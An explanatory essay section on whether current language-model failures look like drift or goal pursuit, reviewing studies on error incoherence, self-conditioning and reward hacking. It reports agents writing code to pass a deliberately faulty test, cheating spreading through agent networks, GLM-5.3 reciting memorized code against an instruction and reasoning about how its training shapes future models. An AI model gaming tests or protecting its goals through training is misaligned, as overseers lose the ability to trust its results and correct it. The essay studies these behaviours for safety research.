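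## Do the failures of current systems look like drift or like pursuit?

Researchers cannot yet observe the catastrophes that the root-cause claim is about, but today's language models fail often enough to study. Some failures resemble a car drifting out of its lane, in that models become less consistent as a task goes on and their mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Other failures look more like the pursuit of a goal, as when a model cheats to pass a test.

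### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They reasoned that a model pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a model with no stable aim, a "hot mess", should go wrong in different ways. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

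error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how widely individual results scatter around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and close to 1 if its mistakes have almost no consistent direction.

For example, suppose a model writes a program 30 times, and each version either passes a test (scored 1) or fails it (scored 0).

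| Passes out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

With a single test, error-incoherence equals the share of attempts that pass. A model that never passes therefore scores zero and counts as perfectly consistent, whether it has a wrong goal or can't solve the problem.

### Longer runs and less consistent errors

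Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 real software problems, and questions about the models' attitudes, such as whether they would accept changes to their training. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question.

Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning and the number of actions. In one extreme example, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers in almost every sample.

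Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. On some questions, a long argument can plausibly support several answers and a short one only one or two, whatever the model.

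Larger models were not reliably more or less consistent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, but the trend was noisy.

Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. A system that acts in the world usually can't average over attempts this way, because it can't return to an earlier state and try the step again. Hägele and colleagues note that variance typically builds up over a run unless something corrects it, which is also true of a drifting car.

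### Networks that copy an optimizer

One of the experiments was behavior cloning in the strict sense. The expert was a program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b).

Here x is the current position, b is the lowest point, and A sets how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. The sharpest curvature was 50 times the gentlest, so the bowl was long and narrow. At each step, the expert moved a distance of 0.005 straight down the slope. The researchers recorded 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps, or about 80 million pairs of position and step.

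They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict, one digit at a time, the expert's step from its position. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers. None received a reward for moving lower. After training, each network started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps from each on its own, adding each predicted step to its current position to get the next position. Any error therefore affected the network's next input.

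The networks always chose the digit they rated most probable, so two runs from the same starting point would have been identical. Variance in this experiment is therefore the scatter among runs that started at different points, and bias is the distance from their average end point to the lowest point.

Error-incoherence rose during the run in every network. Small networks eventually left the expert's path and then stopped making progress, while larger ones followed it for longer. Increasing network size reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

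A network can become less coherent by this measure while getting much better at the task. Suppose bias² and variance both start at 1, and each tenfold increase in size divides bias² by 10 and variance by 3. After a hundredfold increase, the total error falls from 2 to about 0.12, but the share due to variance rises from 50% to 92%.

The experiment shows that copying single steps can be enough to reproduce the overall direction of an expert's pursuit. The larger networks ended up, on average, close to a target nobody had rewarded them for reaching. Most of their remaining error was scatter, which compounding errors could produce.

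But this doesn't show that the networks had acquired the expert's objective. Their only input was the position, so if the researchers had moved the lowest point after training, the networks would have taken the same steps as before and headed for its old location, like the cloned car with reversed steering. The expert didn't plan ahead, so a network can copy it by learning which way to step from each position, without representing where the steps lead.

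Low bias is also weak evidence that a network has an objective. If the starting points were spread evenly around the lowest point, a network that never moved would have almost no bias, because its end points would average out to the lowest point. The small networks evidently did something other than stay still, since they had more bias than the large ones.

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The small networks missed the target because they couldn't reach it, and nothing suggests they were optimizing for a different one. The experiment therefore can't show whether a network that could optimize for a different target would learn the right one first. A reader who defended the study thought it was still some evidence that networks learn the right target before they become good optimizers.

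### Can inconsistent errors rule out a goal?

In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of goals the AI wasn't trained to pursue. They imagined an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

RobertM replies that a high share of variance in a system's errors is weak evidence of whether it has a goal. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a far smaller bias would count as almost entirely incoherent, yet it would make so few errors that it could carry out a long plan. The measure doesn't show what that plan would be for. A system hiding its goal would also give the desired answers while anyone was measuring it.

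Another reader pointed out that acting at random is sometimes the best way to achieve a goal. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same choice is easy to beat, so a good player varies their choices. That player would look incoherent to someone comparing many games.

Consistent errors don't prove that a system has a goal either. Suppose a car trained to imitate human drivers always starts from the same place, on an empty road in the same light, and always gives the same command for the same image. If it drifts off the road once, it will do so at the same bend every time. All of its error is then bias rather than variance, even though it isn't pursuing anything.

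The study's defender had a better argument for treating inconsistency as evidence. A capable agent with a wrong goal has no reason to vary its behavior unless variation helps, so it should usually fail in a consistent way, as the agent in CoinRun did. An agent that changed its goal every day would undo its own work. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against a stable wrong goal. The evidence is weak in this study because an exam question or a software test gives a model little opportunity to pursue a goal of its own.

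One of the researchers agreed with some of the criticism and said the blog post in particular overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The researcher also suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured.

The paper's conclusions are narrower than the dispute might suggest. It covers mainly tasks with a known right answer, because bias has no meaning without one, and it doesn't test why errors become less consistent. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the training objective's departure from what the designers wanted. They think the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they would expect it to dominate as models improved if the training objective were badly chosen. They therefore think their results make it relatively more important to study badly specified goals and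 reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Hägele and colleagues compared separate attempts at a task, but compounding error happens within a single attempt. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely.

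They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. If a model gets each turn right with the same probability p, it has an even chance of still being free of mistakes after

ln(0.5) / ln(p) turns.

If a model's accuracy on each turn is constant at 99%, about half of its runs will still be free of mistakes after 69 turns. At 99.9%, the figure is 693 turns. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes by turn 15, so its average accuracy over those turns can't have been much above 95%.

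Accuracy fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn can't explain the decline. Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation grew longer, or because the models' earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

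Both causes reduced accuracy. Even with an error-free history, the models in the main experiment did worse at turn 100 than at the start, and they did worse still as the history contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also became less accurate as the researchers added errors.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text. If a conversation is full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. This resembles the car that keeps braking because its input includes its own braking. Unlike in ordinary drift, though, a model that continues a pattern of errors may be predicting text very well, so better prediction won't necessarily fix the problem.

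Training on outcomes seems to help. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reward may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They may also have benefited from starting each turn afresh, since their earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation. Removing earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason first, which supports the second explanation.

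Reasoning also lengthened the tasks that models could finish in a single answer. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These models are from 2025, and their successors can complete far longer tasks. But reasoning did not remove every kind of inconsistency. The models that Hägele and colleagues tested also reasoned first, and they still became less consistent when they reasoned for longer.

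### Cheating that spreads among agents

A model that aims for a correct outcome may resist its own earlier mistakes, but it may also try to reach that outcome in a forbidden way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer. In team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually labeled as accepted or rejected.

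Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a cheat labeled accepted | 94% |

Some of this looks like pursuit. When Vaid gave agents working alone the sentence about acceptance, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence contained no cheat to copy and told agents only what would follow from passing the tests. Many changed their behavior accordingly, which is part of being goal-directed. Agents also copied a cheat less often, 68% of the time instead of 96%, when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater.

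But 68% is still high for agents that had just read about a penalty. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to cheat. Vaid suggests that the record may also influence agents by showing them how to cheat. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only example of code that passed, and language models readily adopt solutions they find in their input.

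Cheating spread in a way that resembled compounding error. In networks of 256 agents, one planted agent cheated in every round, and each agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbors. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Each cheat changed what other agents saw and made further cheating more likely, just as a steering error changes the next camera image.

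Cheating also depended on what was in the conversation. Agents cheated on a second problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if their first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A lasting goal might have passed through the notes, so the smaller gap looks more like a model continuing a pattern than pursuing a goal, although the first agent may have left its reasons out.

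Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behavior spreading among agents outside the laboratory, but warns that those agents may already have been inclined to cheat.

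A model can also break a rule by copying memorized text. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, would obey an instruction not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking and warned that rewarding such answers in training could reinforce the rule-breaking. But a system trained to predict text might also recite familiar code without any aim, so the behavior fits both explanations.

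### Reasoning about training

Drift is a poor explanation when a model considers how its training will change later models. In October 2026, the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, that GLM-5.3 occasionally did this unprompted. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo Research warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

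In their reply to the deceptive-alignment argument, Cohen and Hutter doubted that a planner inside an imitator would have any source of beliefs about its own training. GLM-5.3 shows that a language model can express such beliefs and reason from them, but it isn't a pure imitator, so it doesn't show that imitation alone would produce them.

OpenAI found that models can reason about rewards and get them wrong. In a test of whether it would refuse dangerous instructions, a model may recognize that it is being tested but wrongly conclude that obedience will earn the reward. Such a model would be pursuing reward but mistaken about what earns it. By the end of reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, some of the reasoning about rewards was so elaborate that OpenAI found it hard to say whether the model thought it was in training.

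Written reasoning alone doesn't establish that a model has a goal, because the model may have learned to write like a character with one, as with emergent misalignment. The forum post *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing an action's consequences from letting that knowledge affect the choice. It takes recent incidents as some evidence that agents can know the consequences and still fail to act on that knowledge. For GLM-5.3, the stronger evidence of a goal would be that its reasoning about future models changed what it did during training.

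### Why current models are not clean tests

The argument from compounding errors is about systems that only copy. Today's leading language models have usually learned from both copying and rewards.

GLM-5.3's thoughts about future models could come from human writing about AI, from rewards for anticipating consequences, or from both. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the developers trained agents based on an earlier model, GLM-4.5, using self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, and supervision based on outcomes. For GLM-5, they built a larger system for reinforcement learning on long tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that they produced GLM-5.3 by applying its predecessor's training recipe, which includes reinforcement learning, to more varied simulated workplaces.

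Failures that look like drift have mixed origins too. When Sonnet 4 changes its answer from one attempt to the next, the cause could be conflicting patterns in the text it learned to predict or later training that didn't make its answers consistent. Vaid tested finished models and didn't vary their training, so those results can't show whether the agents learned to cheat from rewards.

Sinha and colleagues came closest to separating the two influences by comparing versions of Qwen3 with and without reinforcement learning for reasoning. Their results suggest that rewards can reduce one kind of compounding error. But the versions also differed in whether they reasoned before answering and in how much of their earlier work they saw, so even this comparison can't isolate the effect of rewards.
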